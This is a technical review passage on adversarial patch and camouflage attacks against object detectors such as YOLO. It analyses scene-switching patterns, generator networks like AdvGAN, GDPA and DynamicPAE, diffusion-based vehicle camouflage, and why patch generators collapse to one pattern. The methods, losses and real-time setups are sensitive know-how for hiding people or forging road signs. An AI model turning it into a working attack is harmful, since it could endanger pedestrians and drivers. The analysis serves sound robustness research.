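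Training against creases or lighting changes, as in *DAP*, helps an attacker find a good patch for the left side, but no single pattern can go below that value. The right side depends on how much the best patch differs from scene to scene and how well the observation distinguishes those scenes.

Suppose there are two equally likely scenes, A and B, and three possible patches. Patch 1 leaves the detector's confidence at 0.1 in scene A and 0.7 in scene B. Patch 2 does the reverse. Patch 3 leaves it at 0.45 in both. The lowest mean confidence a single patch can achieve is 0.4, with patch 1 or patch 2. An attacker who always recognises the scene uses patch 1 in A and patch 2 in B, and the mean confidence falls to 0.1. Observing is then worth 0.3. If the attacker recognises the scene correctly only 75% of the time, the mean is

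$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.25$$

and observing is worth 0.15. At 50%, the observation is no better than a coin toss and its value is zero.

As with the even and uneven patterns compared earlier, the ranking changes if attack success rate is the score.

| Attacker's choice | Mean confidence | Success rate, threshold 0.5 | Success rate, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 in both scenes | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
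| Patch 3 in both scenes | 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| Patch 1 or 2 by scene, always right | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Patch 1 or 2 by scene, right 75% of the time | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

At a threshold of 0.5, patch 3 hides the target in both scenes, so observing adds nothing. An attacker who switches patches and is right 75% of the time succeeds less often than one who always uses patch 3, although the detector's mean confidence is much lower with switching. The inequality still holds, because an attacker who cared about the success rate would ignore the observation and use patch 3. At a threshold of 0.4, patch 3 fails in both scenes, and the same imperfect observation raises the best success rate from 50% to 75%. A generator's lead over a static patch can thus appear or disappear with the threshold, even with the same patches and scenes.

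### What switching gained in experiments

Hoory and colleagues are best known for misleading YOLOv2 in up to 90% of video frames. They filmed a car in an underground car park from four metres away and counted a frame as a success if the detector reported no car, even if it reported a truck instead. The 90% comes from a film of the car's side with one pattern on the screens throughout. When they used two patterns for the same views, the success rate fell to 12%.

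Switching helped only at the back of the car, over an arc of 45 degrees. There the best single set of patterns succeeded in 74% of frames and the best pair in 81%. But these figures come from different loss functions, and with the one that gave 74%, two patterns reached only 67.6%. The number of screens mattered more than switching: with that same loss, adding a second screen raised the success rate from 43% to 74% without any switching. Over a full quarter circle, with the best patterns for each part, the attack succeeded in 80% of frames. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, it succeeded in at most 23%, because sunlight reflected off the screens.

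The results got worse with three or four patterns at the back, although in theory they shouldn't, because an attacker with four patterns could show the same one four times. But the inequality describes the best possible patches, and real ones come from a limited optimisation on limited data. Hoory and colleagues trained on 471 video frames, so four equal groups would leave fewer than 120 frames for each pattern. The same risk applies to a generator, which has to learn a good response to every observation from a finite training set.

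Chahe and colleagues displayed the pattern away from its target. One robot car carried the screen, and the aim was to make a second car's YOLOv5 model detect a stop sign in place of another road sign. They grouped their recordings by distance into near, middle and far, and optimised one pattern for each group. For comparison, they also optimised a single pattern on all the recordings. The switched patterns and the single pattern appeared on the same screen, which makes this a fairly clean test of switching. An attack succeeded if the detector reported a stop sign with confidence above 0.5.

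Switching raised the success rate from 30.0% to 39.9% for "go straight" signs, from 22.1% to 27.4% for "turn" signs and from 15.2% to 18.0% for pedestrian signs, an average gain of six percentage points. The attack depended more on a small network, trained on photographs of the screen, that imitates how a camera records the displayed colours. Without it, the patterns worked in simulation but never on the real screen.

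Chen and colleagues tested their patterns on people in two forms, a fixed patch of foil and insulating tape and the switchable array. They report that switching raised the average attack success rate by 13 to 15%. The table gives the success rates of both forms as percentages.

| Pattern | Fixed patch, open country | Fixed patch, city | Array, open country | Array, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.4 | 52.8 | – | – |
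| Optimised for open country | 91.2 | 31.0 | 82.4 | 41.7 |
| Optimised for cities | 68.6 | 80.4 | 68.6 | 56.3 |

The 13 to 15% is the difference between showing the right and the wrong pattern on the array: 82.4% against 68.6% in open country, and 56.3% against 41.7% in the city. But an attacker who can't see the scene wouldn't always wear the wrong pattern. If both settings are equally common, the city pattern alone averages 62.4% and switching averages 69.3%, so observing adds about seven points, half of what the paper reports. The gain might be even smaller against a general pattern, but there is none for the array to compare with.

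The samples were probably also small. The array's success rates exactly match 42 and 35 successes in 51 images, and 27 and 20 successes in 48, although larger multiples would fit as well. If the samples were that small, the right and wrong patterns differed by seven images in each comparison.

The fixed patches show a larger effect. Matching the pattern to the setting succeeds 85.8% of the time on average, against 74.5% for wearing the city pattern everywhere, so observing the scene would add about 11 points. The general pattern, which was optimised for both settings, does worse than the city pattern, averaging 67.6%, and a comparison with it alone would have put the gain at 18 points. Indoors, all three patterns succeed between 93% and 95% of the time, so an attacker there would gain almost nothing from choosing between them.

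With these fixed patches, the pattern for open country succeeds only 31% of the time in the city, and the two mismatched cases average 49.8%. An attacker who always picks the pattern that matches the observed surroundings would have to recognise them correctly about 69% of the time to do better than wearing the city pattern everywhere. With the array, mismatches reduce success less, and recognising the surroundings slightly more often than chance is enough. The experiments in *AdvDyn* do not include a sensor, so they don't show how often a real system would recognise its surroundings correctly.

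## Generators that make a patch for each scene

Switching between stored patterns works only if the attacker can sort all scenes into a few groups beforehand. Optimising a new pattern for every scene avoids this limit, but Hu and colleagues needed about nine seconds per image to do so with projected gradient descent (PGD) against YOLOv5-s. A scene-conditioned generator does the optimisation during training instead.

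### Paying for the optimisation once

The general name for this is amortised optimisation. In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it over the period in which it brings a benefit. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, uses the term for methods that learn to predict the solutions of a problem when somebody has to solve many similar versions of it. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), which applies the idea to moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost, sets out the general form. Let $J(z;c)$ be the cost of a solution $z$ in a context $c$. Ordinary optimisation searches for the best $z$ again in every context. The amortised version searches once, for the weights $w$ of a network $N$:

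$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J(N_{w}(c);\,c)\big]$$

The generator takes a scene as input and produces a patch for it, and is trained to minimize the detector's confidence in the target. Training needs no examples of good patches, because the detector's confidence measures how well each proposed patch works.

The chain rule of calculus shows how this relates to PGD:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

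The first factor on the right is the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, which PGD uses to improve one patch for one image. Training passes the same gradient on to the network's weights. All scenes share those weights, so an update computed on one scene also changes the patches for all the others. The network can therefore produce a useful patch for a scene outside its training data, but that patch is rarely the best one for the scene. In a test where the patch was always in the same place, 512 steps of PGD lowered the AP50 of YOLOv5-s to 1.7%, while the generator by Hu and colleagues lowered it to 13.7%.

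Training a generator saves time over PGD only if an attacker needs many patches. Hu and colleagues trained their generator against YOLOv5-s for 22.6 hours on one graphics card. At nine seconds per image, PGD could have made about 9,000 patches in that time, though they timed it on a different card. That is enough for six minutes of video at 25 frames per second, so the generator takes less time overall if an attacker needs a new patch for every frame of a longer video. It saves no time over a static patch. Optimising a T-SEA patch took 21.6 hours, and the patch needs no computing afterwards, so a generator is worth the extra effort only if its patches work better.

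### From altered images to generated patches

Researchers first used amortisation to alter whole images. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to change pictures of handwritten digits so that a classifier would read a different digit. They compare this to artistic style transfer, where researchers first repainted each picture by gradient descent and later trained a network to do it in one pass. Their loss penalises both changes to the image and the distance between the classifier's output and the desired one. Cutting the weight on image changes to a tenth raised one network design's success rate from 69% to 96%, but made the digits harder to recognise. The attack transferred badly to other classifiers. One design succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training, but on only 8% to 29% against four others.

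Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a network that judges how natural the result looks. In their method, AdvGAN, a generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and outputs a small change $G(x)$ to its pixels. A discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish the changed images from originals, while the target classifier $f$ keeps its weights. To make $f$ output a chosen label $y^{*}$, the training adjusts $G$ to lower

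$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x+G(x),y^{*})\big]+a\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)\big]+b\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-\epsilon)\big]$$

The first term is small when the classifier outputs $y^{*}$. The second falls when the discriminator classifies a changed image as an original. The third is zero until the change exceeds the size $\epsilon$, and $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms. On handwritten digits, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. The discriminator, which was meant to keep the images natural, therefore seems to have strengthened the attack as well.

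The trained generator made 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds. A method that uses a single gradient step took 0.06 seconds, and step-by-step optimisation took more than three hours. These times exclude the generator's training.

Xiao and colleagues call their setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier's gradients during training but no access to it afterwards. The same holds for a physical generator, so the device the attacker carries doesn't have to contain the detector. When Xiao and colleagues had no gradients, they trained a copy on the classifier's outputs and attacked the copy. Against one classifier of small photographs, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of images when the copy was trained once on ordinary images, and on 78.5% when they kept updating the copy with the classifier's outputs for the generator's latest images.

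Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, moved from faint changes to visible patches and trained the network to choose the location as well. In their method, GDPA, an encoder $E$ turns the image into a list of features. Two heads, each a single layer, use the same features. The head $H_L$ determines the patch's location and the head $H_P$ its pattern:

$$(l_x,l_y)=\tanh\!\big(H_L(E(x))/\beta\big),\qquad p=0.5\,\tanh\!\big(H_P(E(x))\big)+0.5$$

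The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The coordinates start from the centre of the image, so the first formula keeps the patch within the image's borders. The second formula changes the range to 0 to 1, the range of valid colour values. Li and Ji set $\beta$ to 3,000. Without such a large divisor, an output of only 3 would give a coordinate of 0.995, close to the border, where tanh is so flat that almost no gradient would remain to move the patch back.

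Training the patch's location is also difficult, because moving the patch in whole-pixel steps gives no usable gradient. Li and Ji therefore compute each pixel of the shifted patch as a weighted mix of neighbouring pixels. The patch can then move by a fraction of a pixel, and training can use the gradient to find which direction helps.

Learning where to place the patch helped most when the patch was small. On photographs of ten people's faces, patches covering 1% of the image fooled the classifier in 46.3% of cases with learned locations and in 35.4% with random ones. At 10% of the image, the rates were 99.5% and 96.5%. GDPA took 2.76 seconds for 470 images, or about 6 milliseconds each, 39 to 90 times faster than methods that ran 50 optimisation steps per image. Li and Ji also wanted this speed for defence, because training a classifier to resist patches requires new attacks at every step.

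In all of their tests, they inserted the patches digitally into images and attacked classifiers of faces, traffic signs and everyday photographs, not object detectors. Unlike a physical attacker, the generator received the exact image that the classifier would process and could put the patch anywhere in it, even in the empty space beside a face.

Some newer generators still produce static patches, like the GAN-based methods described earlier. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), the generator receives a seed patch, and training penalises differences between its output and that seed. Training also pastes the patch into images, but the trained generator produces the same patch from a given seed, whatever the scene.

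### What the DynamicPAE generator receives

The previous section gave the problem that Hu and colleagues set: a generator $G$ has to produce successful patches from an observation $o$ alone. To make this trainable, they replace success with an average loss. In the same notation, the objective is

$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\mid x}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\mid x,t}\Big[L\big(f(x\oplus(G(o),t))\big)\Big]$$

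The scene $x$ is a training photograph. The transformation $t$ depends on where the people in it stand, and the program derives $o$ from both. This is amortised optimisation, except that the loss depends on the whole context while the network receives only $o$. The best possible generator therefore reaches the right side of the earlier inequality about the value of an observation.

| Input | Content | Purpose |
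|---|---|---|
| Local image | The part of the picture around the patch | Matching the patch to its surroundings |
| Global image | The whole picture, randomly distorted | Finding what affects the detector's response |
| Location mask | 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, distorted like the global image | Locating the patch in the global image |
| Attack weight λ | A number from 0 to 1 | Favouring blending in (0) or attack (1) |

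The distortions imitate the differences between the attacker's view and the victim's. If the generator always received an exact copy of the victim's image, it could come to depend on details that a real attacker's camera would miss. The program applies the same random changes to the global image and the mask, so that the mask still marks the right spot, and tries again if the result is invalid.

An exact mask mattered little. When Hu and colleagues gave the generator a location unrelated to the patch's position, the AP50 of YOLOv5-s rose only from 14.9% to 16.3%. The generator could probably estimate the position well enough because the patches always lay between 40% and 60% of the way across the person's box. With random tilts in three dimensions, the inaccurate location weakened the attack more, and AP50 rose from 19.9% to 24.0%.

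The network takes λ as $-\log(\max\{\lambda,e^{-10}\})$, which is 0 for λ = 1, about 0.7 for λ = 0.5, 2.3 for λ = 0.1 and 10 for λ = 0. The logarithm spreads out the small values, where the patch should be nearly invisible. Users can change λ without retraining, so one network can produce anything from a near copy of the background to its strongest attack.

### From the inputs to a patch

Two ResNets process the images. A ResNet is a standard image network whose layers add corrections to a signal that also passes straight through. One ResNet receives the local image, and the other receives the global image with the mask attached to it. Small fully connected networks ($\mathrm{MLP}$) then convert both results and the attack weight into lists of numbers of equal length, which the encoder adds together:

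$$z=\mathrm{MLP}_1\Big(\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_2(R_1(o_{loc}))\big)+\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_3(R_2(o_{glob},m))\big)+\mathrm{MLP}_4\big(-\log\max\{\lambda,e^{-10}\}\big)\Big)$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the ResNets, $m$ is the mask, and $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers so that neither image dominates the sum. The result $z$ is the latent vector. It is the only input to the next stage, so it has to carry all the scene information the generator uses.

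That stage is a decoder, which turns $z$ into a picture. GDPA uses a single layer. Hu and colleagues use a smaller version of the decoder from BigGAN, a network built to generate realistic photographs. They removed its self-attention module, which relates distant parts of an image. They train the decoder to reconstruct ordinary photographs alongside the attack, without a discriminator, and this reconstruction keeps the patches more natural when λ is low.

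The program then rotates, resizes and shifts the patch (an affine transformation) and pastes it into the scene as it would a static patch. GDPA learns where to place the patch, but here the program picks the location at random and the generator has to make a patch that works there. This suits a physical attacker, whose screen stays where it is mounted.

The attack loss is the confidence of the most confident box that overlaps the target:

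$$L_{atk}=\max_{i}\; s_i\,\big[\mathrm{IoU}_i>0.3\big]$$

$s_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, and $\mathrm{IoU}_i$ is its overlap with the true box around the target person. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose the detector outputs three boxes. Two are on the target, one with confidence 0.9 and overlap 0.8 and the other with confidence 0.6 and overlap 0.5. The third is on a neighbour, with confidence 0.95 and an overlap of only 0.1 with the target. The loss is 0.9. Without the overlap condition it would be 0.95, and the generator would be trained to hide a neighbour who isn't wearing the patch.

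Under this condition, a confident box with an overlap of 0.29 counts as no detection, though it might still cover the target's head and shoulders. The bracket has no gradient, so training doesn't directly push boxes below the limit, but the loss doesn't penalize this either. A low loss can therefore hide the problem Cao and colleagues found in the usual scores, which count a shrunken box on a pedestrian as a miss.

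### One training step

Suppose the program samples a photograph of a woman at a bus stop. The dataset gives the box around her, and the program picks a random spot near the middle of the box for the patch. It also samples an attack weight, say 0.7. It then cuts out the local image, distorts the global image and the mask, and feeds all the inputs to the generator, which outputs a patch.

Next the program rotates and resizes the patch, pastes it into the undistorted photograph and runs the detector on the result to compute the attack loss. A second loss measures how much the patch changes the photograph. With λ = 0.7, the total loss contains 0.7 times the attack loss and 0.3 times the second loss, which the program rescales to keep the two in balance. The second loss makes the patch blend in and gives the generator a steadier training signal than the attack loss alone.

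The gradient of the total then passes backwards through the detector, the pasting operation, the decoder and the encoders. An optimiser updates the generator's weights but not the detector's. Each step uses a batch of photographs, each with its own patch position and attack weight.

Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the victim detector accounts for most of the computation. The generator uses 5.45 billion operations per patch, while the tested detectors use between 8.7 billion and 267 billion per image. Training a generator therefore takes about as much computation per step as optimising a static patch, which also requires a forward and backward pass through the detector.

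### One pass at run time, and what "real time" leaves out

The detector and the losses are not needed at run time. Hu and colleagues run the trained generator on a laptop connected to a camera and a display. The camera films the scene, the software prepares the inputs, the generator computes a patch in one forward pass, and the display shows it. The cycle then repeats.

The generator trains on images of people without patches. In use, a camera filming the wearer would also film the display, so each new input would contain the previous patch unless the software removed it. This could make the patches less effective than in digital tests, or make them flicker.

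The generator has 29.29 million parameters and uses 5.45 billion operations per patch, compared with 4.09 billion for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. On a laptop RTX 4050 graphics card limited to 50 watts, it made a patch in 10.95 milliseconds, or about 91 patches per second. Hu and colleagues give the figure as 12 milliseconds in their introduction.

These figures leave out delays from the camera and the display. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, and a display that refreshes 60 times per second can show a new patch every 17 milliseconds. If an event just misses a frame and the finished patch just misses a refresh, the response takes about 61 milliseconds, including 11 for the generator. A car at 50 km/h travels 85 cm in that time. Exposure, data transfer and finding the patch's location in the image add further delay. With this equipment,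 a faster network would shorten the total delay only slightly.

How much the delay weakens the attack depends on how quickly the best patch changes. The same patch may still work a second later for somebody standing at a bus stop, but even a 61-millisecond delay could matter for a screen on a car driving out of a tunnel.

Hu and colleagues describe their method as the first generative framework for scene-aware physical attacks in real time. Their claim depends on the word "physical", since GDPA had already produced a new patch for each image in one pass. They distinguish their method from an earlier attack that uses reinforcement learning to steer a laser beam, because that attack can control only a few properties of the beam.

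### Camouflage from the surroundings, made offline

The same idea can extend from a patch to an object's whole visible surface. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) restyles pictures of vehicles to match their surroundings and mislead a detector. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A second network, ControlNet, steers this process with extra inputs, including the vehicle's brightness pattern, which helps keep windows, wheels and shadows in place while the colours and textures change.

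The image-level strategy takes the style from a band of pixels around the vehicle. In the scene-level strategy, a multimodal language model (one that handles both images and text) sorts the images into types, such as parking lots or lakes, and names something that naturally belongs in each. Stable Diffusion then generates a picture of that thing, and every image of that type uses the picture's style. For example, cars in parking lots take on the look of trees, and boats on lakes take on the look of water.

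Fang and colleagues train ControlNet in two stages. In the first, it learns to transfer the style while preserving the vehicle's structure, without any detector. In the second, they add a loss that rewards the network when the detector classifies the vehicle as background, and another that keeps the colours close to those from the first stage. Since a detector needs a finished picture, they estimate one in a single step from a partly noisy version, which avoids passing gradients through the whole denoising sequence.

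The trained system needs no new optimisation for each image, so it is amortised in the same sense as AdvGAN. But it doesn't run in real time, because each image takes 30 denoising steps and between 7.0 and 8.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 100 metres in that time. The system is faster than two earlier styling attacks, which optimise each image separately and took 22 to 34 seconds, but more than 600 times slower than the generator by Hu and colleagues. In the physical test, which was also offline, Fang and colleagues photographed 3D-printed models, computed the camouflage, projected it onto the models and photographed them again.

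Fang and colleagues note that the image-level strategy would require continually repainting a vehicle as it moves. Even instant generation would not remove this need. To avoid it, they designed the scene-level strategy so that a vehicle could keep one style throughout a type of scene. They say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to treat camouflage attacks on detectors in real images as conditional image editing.

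Their results allow a rough test of whether matching the immediate surroundings strengthens the attack. The table gives AP50 under attack for two detectors on two datasets, COCO and LINZ (aerial views of New Zealand).

| Detector and images | No attack | Image-level style | Scene-level style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, LINZ | 98.3% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 85.6% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
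| ViTDet, LINZ | 97.8% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| ViTDet, COCO | 91.4% | 19.2% | 12.5% |

The image-level style is stronger against Faster R-CNN, and the scene-level style is stronger against ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. Averaged over the four rows, they leave AP50 at 16.6% and 16.9% respectively, so matching the immediate surroundings was not consistently better than matching a style shared by a whole type of scene. The comparison is weak evidence about generators trained only to attack, because the style losses reward a matching appearance whether or not it helps fool the detector. Both strategies also compute a new camouflage from each vehicle's picture, so neither produces a static pattern.

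## Why training collapses to a single patch

The training step in the previous section combines an attack loss with a loss for blending in. Hu and colleagues also trained their generator on the attack loss alone, using COCO photographs and a YOLOv5 detector, and compared the patches it made for different people. The patches looked the same, differing only by faint changes in individual pixels. They still worked as attacks, so the problem would not have been visible from the detector's score alone. But the generator now did no more than a static patch, which needs no computing during use.

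This failure is called collapse. A collapsed generator receives a view of the scene but does not use it, so it can do no better than the best single patch. That patch's performance is the left side of the earlier inequality about the value of an observation.

### Two better-known failures that look similar

Hu and colleagues use the term "mode collapse", which comes from research on GANs. A GAN's generator is supposed to produce images as varied as its training photographs. In mode collapse it produces only a few kinds, such as one breed of dog in one pose, because those already fool the discriminator. This is always a failure for a GAN, because variety is the goal. A patch generator has no discriminator and no collection of good patches to learn from, and its collapse is a failure only if different scenes call for different patches. If one patch worked best in every scene, a perfect generator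 would output that patch every time.

The other related failure is posterior collapse in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses an image into a latent vector and rebuilds the image from it. Training adds noise to the latent vector and penalises vectors that stray from a fixed distribution. If the penalty dominates, the latent vector carries no information about the image and the decoder ignores it. The decoder in a collapsed patch generator also ignores its input, but Hu and colleagues point out that the noise has a different source. A VAE's designer adds the noise and can reduce it, whereas the noise in patch training comes from imitating the changes of position, size and angle that a real patch undergoes. Reducing that noise produces a patch that fails in the physical world.

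### The explanation in steps

Hu and colleagues explain collapse with an argument that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Random transformations make the gradient of the attack loss vary a lot from one sample to the next.
2. Little of that variation depends on the scene.
3. A large part of the gradient is the same for all scenes.
4. Training therefore pushes every patch in the same direction and settles on one shared pattern.

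They state the second premise with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, $H$, measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. Mutual information, $I$, measures by how many bits that uncertainty falls once one knows something else. Here the uncertain quantity is the gradient with respect to the patch $p$, and the something else is the latent vector $z$, which carries everything the decoder receives about the scene. The premise, which they call the limited feedback information restriction, is

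$$\frac{I(\nabla_p L_{atk};\,z)}{H(\nabla_p L_{atk})}<\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. As an illustration, reduce the gradient to one pixel and two directions, brighter or darker. If both are equally likely over all scenes, the entropy is 1 bit. In one half of the scenes the gradient points to "brighter" 55% of the time, and in the other half 45% of the time. Knowing which kind of scene it is lowers the uncertainty to 0.993 bits, so the mutual information is 0.007 bits and the ratio is 0.7%.

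Hu and colleagues use rate-distortion theory to get from this ratio to the size of each part of the gradient. The theory gives the smallest possible error in estimating a quantity from limited information about it. For a normally distributed quantity, $I$ bits leave at least a share $2^{-2I}$ of the variance unexplained, so 0.007 bits leave at least 99%. The part of the gradient that the generator can learn from the scene is therefore weak compared with the rest.

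They split the gradient into two terms, one that depends on $z$ and one that doesn't. They describe the second as the noise from the random transformations, but they also say that its average is large. Noise in the usual sense averages out to zero. Their second term therefore combines two things that behave very differently, and it is clearer to write three:

$$\nabla_p L_{atk} = g_{all} + g_{scene} + g_{rand}$$

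Here $g_{all}$ is the part shared by all scenes, $g_{scene}$ is the part that depends on the scene, and $g_{rand}$ is the random remainder, which has an average of zero. Averaging more samples shrinks $g_{rand}$ but does not change $g_{all}$. The random part can slow training or make it erratic, but only the shared part can steer all patches towards the same pattern.

The information ratio doesn't capture the shared part, because $g_{all}$ is a constant for a given patch, and adding a constant to an uncertain quantity changes neither its entropy nor its mutual information with anything else. The argument therefore needs the third premise. Hu and colleagues base it on the known existence of universal adversarial patterns, which fool a model on many different images. Static patches are an example, and they could not work if the gradients from different scenes had nothing in common.

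### A toy case with numbers

Take a single pixel, and let the shared part of its gradient be 1, the scene-specific part 0.1 in some scenes and −0.1 in others, and the random part noise with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented. Averaging $n$ samples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of samples needed before a signal of size $\mu$ stands out from noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ by a factor of $k$ is

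$$n=\left(\frac{k\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^{2}$$

If the shared part of the signal is ten times as strong as the scene-specific part, the shared part takes $(10 \times 1/1)^2 = 100$ samples and the scene-specific part takes $(10 \times 1/0.1)^2 = 10{,}000$, a hundred times as many.

Those samples also arrive at different rates, because every photograph provides evidence about the shared part, but only photographs of a given kind of scene provide evidence about what that kind needs. Hu and colleagues trained with batches of 32 for 256 passes through about 60,000 boxes around people, or roughly 480,000 steps if each pass covers every box once. The table shows how many steps the toy case would take, depending on how many kinds of scene need their own response.

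| What the generator has to learn | Samples needed | Training steps at 32 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| The shared part | 100 | about 3 |
| The scene-specific part, 2 kinds of scene | 10,000 of each kind | 625 |
| The scene-specific part, 1,000 kinds of scene | 10,000 of each kind | 312,500 |
| The scene-specific part, all 60,000 boxes different | 10,000 of each box | 18,750,000 |

The generator would learn the shared pattern almost at once. With two kinds of scene, collapse would last for about a tenth of a percent of the training before the generator learned to distinguish them. With a thousand kinds, learning to distinguish them would take about two thirds of the training, and if every person needed an unrelated patch, the training would be nearly forty times too short. Learning would take longer than these estimates because the patch changes during training, so gradients sampled early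 on apply to a patch that no longer exists.

Noise can therefore delay a response to the scene for a long time, but in the toy case it never prevents one. Collapse that persists however long training continues needs another cause. Suppose the shared pattern leaves the detector's confidence at 0.30 in two scenes. Each scene has a very different patch that would lower it to 0.10, but every patch in between leaves it above 0.30. Near the shared pattern, gradient descent in both scenes then leads back to that pattern, and no amount of averaging reveals the better patches.

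Hu and colleagues similarly write that training may converge to a local minimum that the second term determines, even after very many steps. They also suspect that effective patches are sparse, with gaps between them. They add that the difficulty doesn't depend on whether the optimiser uses momentum, which updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients. That fits the split into three parts, since a running average reduces the random part and keeps the shared one.

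### What random transformations do to PGD

Hu and colleagues test the first premise using PGD, which optimises a separate patch for each image. If random transformations make the gradient unreliable, PGD should need many more steps when they are applied.

The transformations in this test are fairly mild. The patch stays near the middle of the person's box, its size varies slightly, and it rotates by up to 9 degrees. Without spatial transformations, the patch always has the same position, size and angle, and PGD lowered the AP50 of YOLOv5-s from 79.0% to 48.0% in 8 steps, 11.5% in 32 steps and 3.4% in 128 steps. With the transformations, 128 steps left AP50 at 50.4%, so the attack was weaker than with 8 steps and no transformations.

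Hu and colleagues then gave PGD more computing time by increasing the number of steps and by averaging the gradient over several random transformations at each step, as expectation over transformation (EoT) prescribes. The table gives AP50 on COCO, with the total number of gradients in the third column. The times are for YOLOv5-s and appear to cover a batch of 32 images.

| Transformations per step | Steps | Gradients in total | YOLOv5-s | YOLOv8-n | Time |
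|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 79.0% | 86.4% | – |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 50.4% | 73.8% | 18.6 s |
| 4 | 128 | 512 | 38.1% | 65.9% | 73.8 s |
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 38.0% | 65.1% | 74.1 s |
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 29.0% | 60.2% | 230.3 s |
| 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 27.5% | 58.4% | 295.2 s |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 27.0% | 57.7% | 296.5 s |

The score depends mostly on the total number of gradients. With 512 gradients on YOLOv5-s, PGD scores almost the same whether it takes 128 steps that average four gradients each or 512 noisier steps that use one each. This would be expected if the problem were random noise, because noise also averages out over many small steps. With 2,048 gradients, the noisier steps do slightly better.

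PGD also hadn't converged. Each fourfold increase in the number of gradients lowered the AP50 of YOLOv5-s by roughly 10 to 12 points and that of YOLOv8-n by about 7 to 8, and these drops shrank only slightly as the number grew. Hu and colleagues concede that PGD might beat their generator with enough steps, but they consider the time required unacceptable.

The two settings may not have been tested on the same images. According to the text, the test without transformations used Inria, but the clean score of 79.0% is the one for COCO. If the images did differ, this probably mattered little. In the main comparison, which used 2,048 steps and the transformations, PGD left YOLOv5-s at 27.0% on COCO and 28.3% on Inria, a gap too small to explain the difference between 3.4% and 50.4%.

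A more serious problem is that the transformations make the gradient noisy and also make the task harder. One patch now has to work in many positions and sizes, so even an optimiser with perfect gradients would do worse. The generator's result helps to separate the two effects. On the same COCO images, with patch positions drawn anew for both methods, the generator reached an AP50 of 16.3%. Patches at least that effective on average therefore exist for these images, yet PGD with 2,048 gradients did more than ten points worse. Noise can explain that shortfall, but the difficulty of the task can't. PGD might also have got stuck in a local minimum that the generator avoided, since the generator's weights draw on thousands of other photographs while PGD starts afresh on each image.

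The experiment supports the first premise but does not test the second. PGD works on one image at a time, so it can follow the shared and scene-specific parts together without separating them. A generator has to separate them, and neither the step counts nor the scores show how small the scene-specific part is.

### Noise that a defender adds on purpose

Researchers knew this kind of noise from work on defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a machine learning conference that year. All nine were presented as protecting image classifiers from attackers with full access to the model. Seven seemed strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied the attacker a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still existed. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely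 and one partially.

The paper describes three ways this happens. A defence can include an operation that has no derivative, or it can chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In the third, the one that matters for patches, the defence randomly transforms the input or randomises the network itself, so the gradient changes with every run. An attacker who uses a single random sample then estimates the true gradient incorrectly. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains that a randomised classifier has a distribution of gradients for each image, and that the attacker wants their average.

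To get that average, Athalye and colleagues used EoT, which Athalye had developed with other co-authors for the 3D-printed turtle. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Later papers measured how much the averaging helps. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence for classifiers, reports attacks with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack by 5.8 points when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the colour range, and by about 19 points when the limit was between 4/255 and 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 added only 1.1 points at the 1/255 limit, but still added 6.3 at 8/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which attacks other defences, five samples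 clearly worked better than one, while ten added little and took much longer. Such diminishing returns are typical of averaging. If the noise in one sample is 1, it is 0.45 in the mean of five samples, 0.32 with ten and 0.22 with twenty.

Hu and colleagues conclude that simulated transformations and randomised defences have similar effects on patch attacks. The mathematics is the same, but Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design causes the problem. Patch training involves no defence. The attacker adds the randomness to prepare the patch for the real world and could remove it at any time, but the patch would then work only in the simulation.

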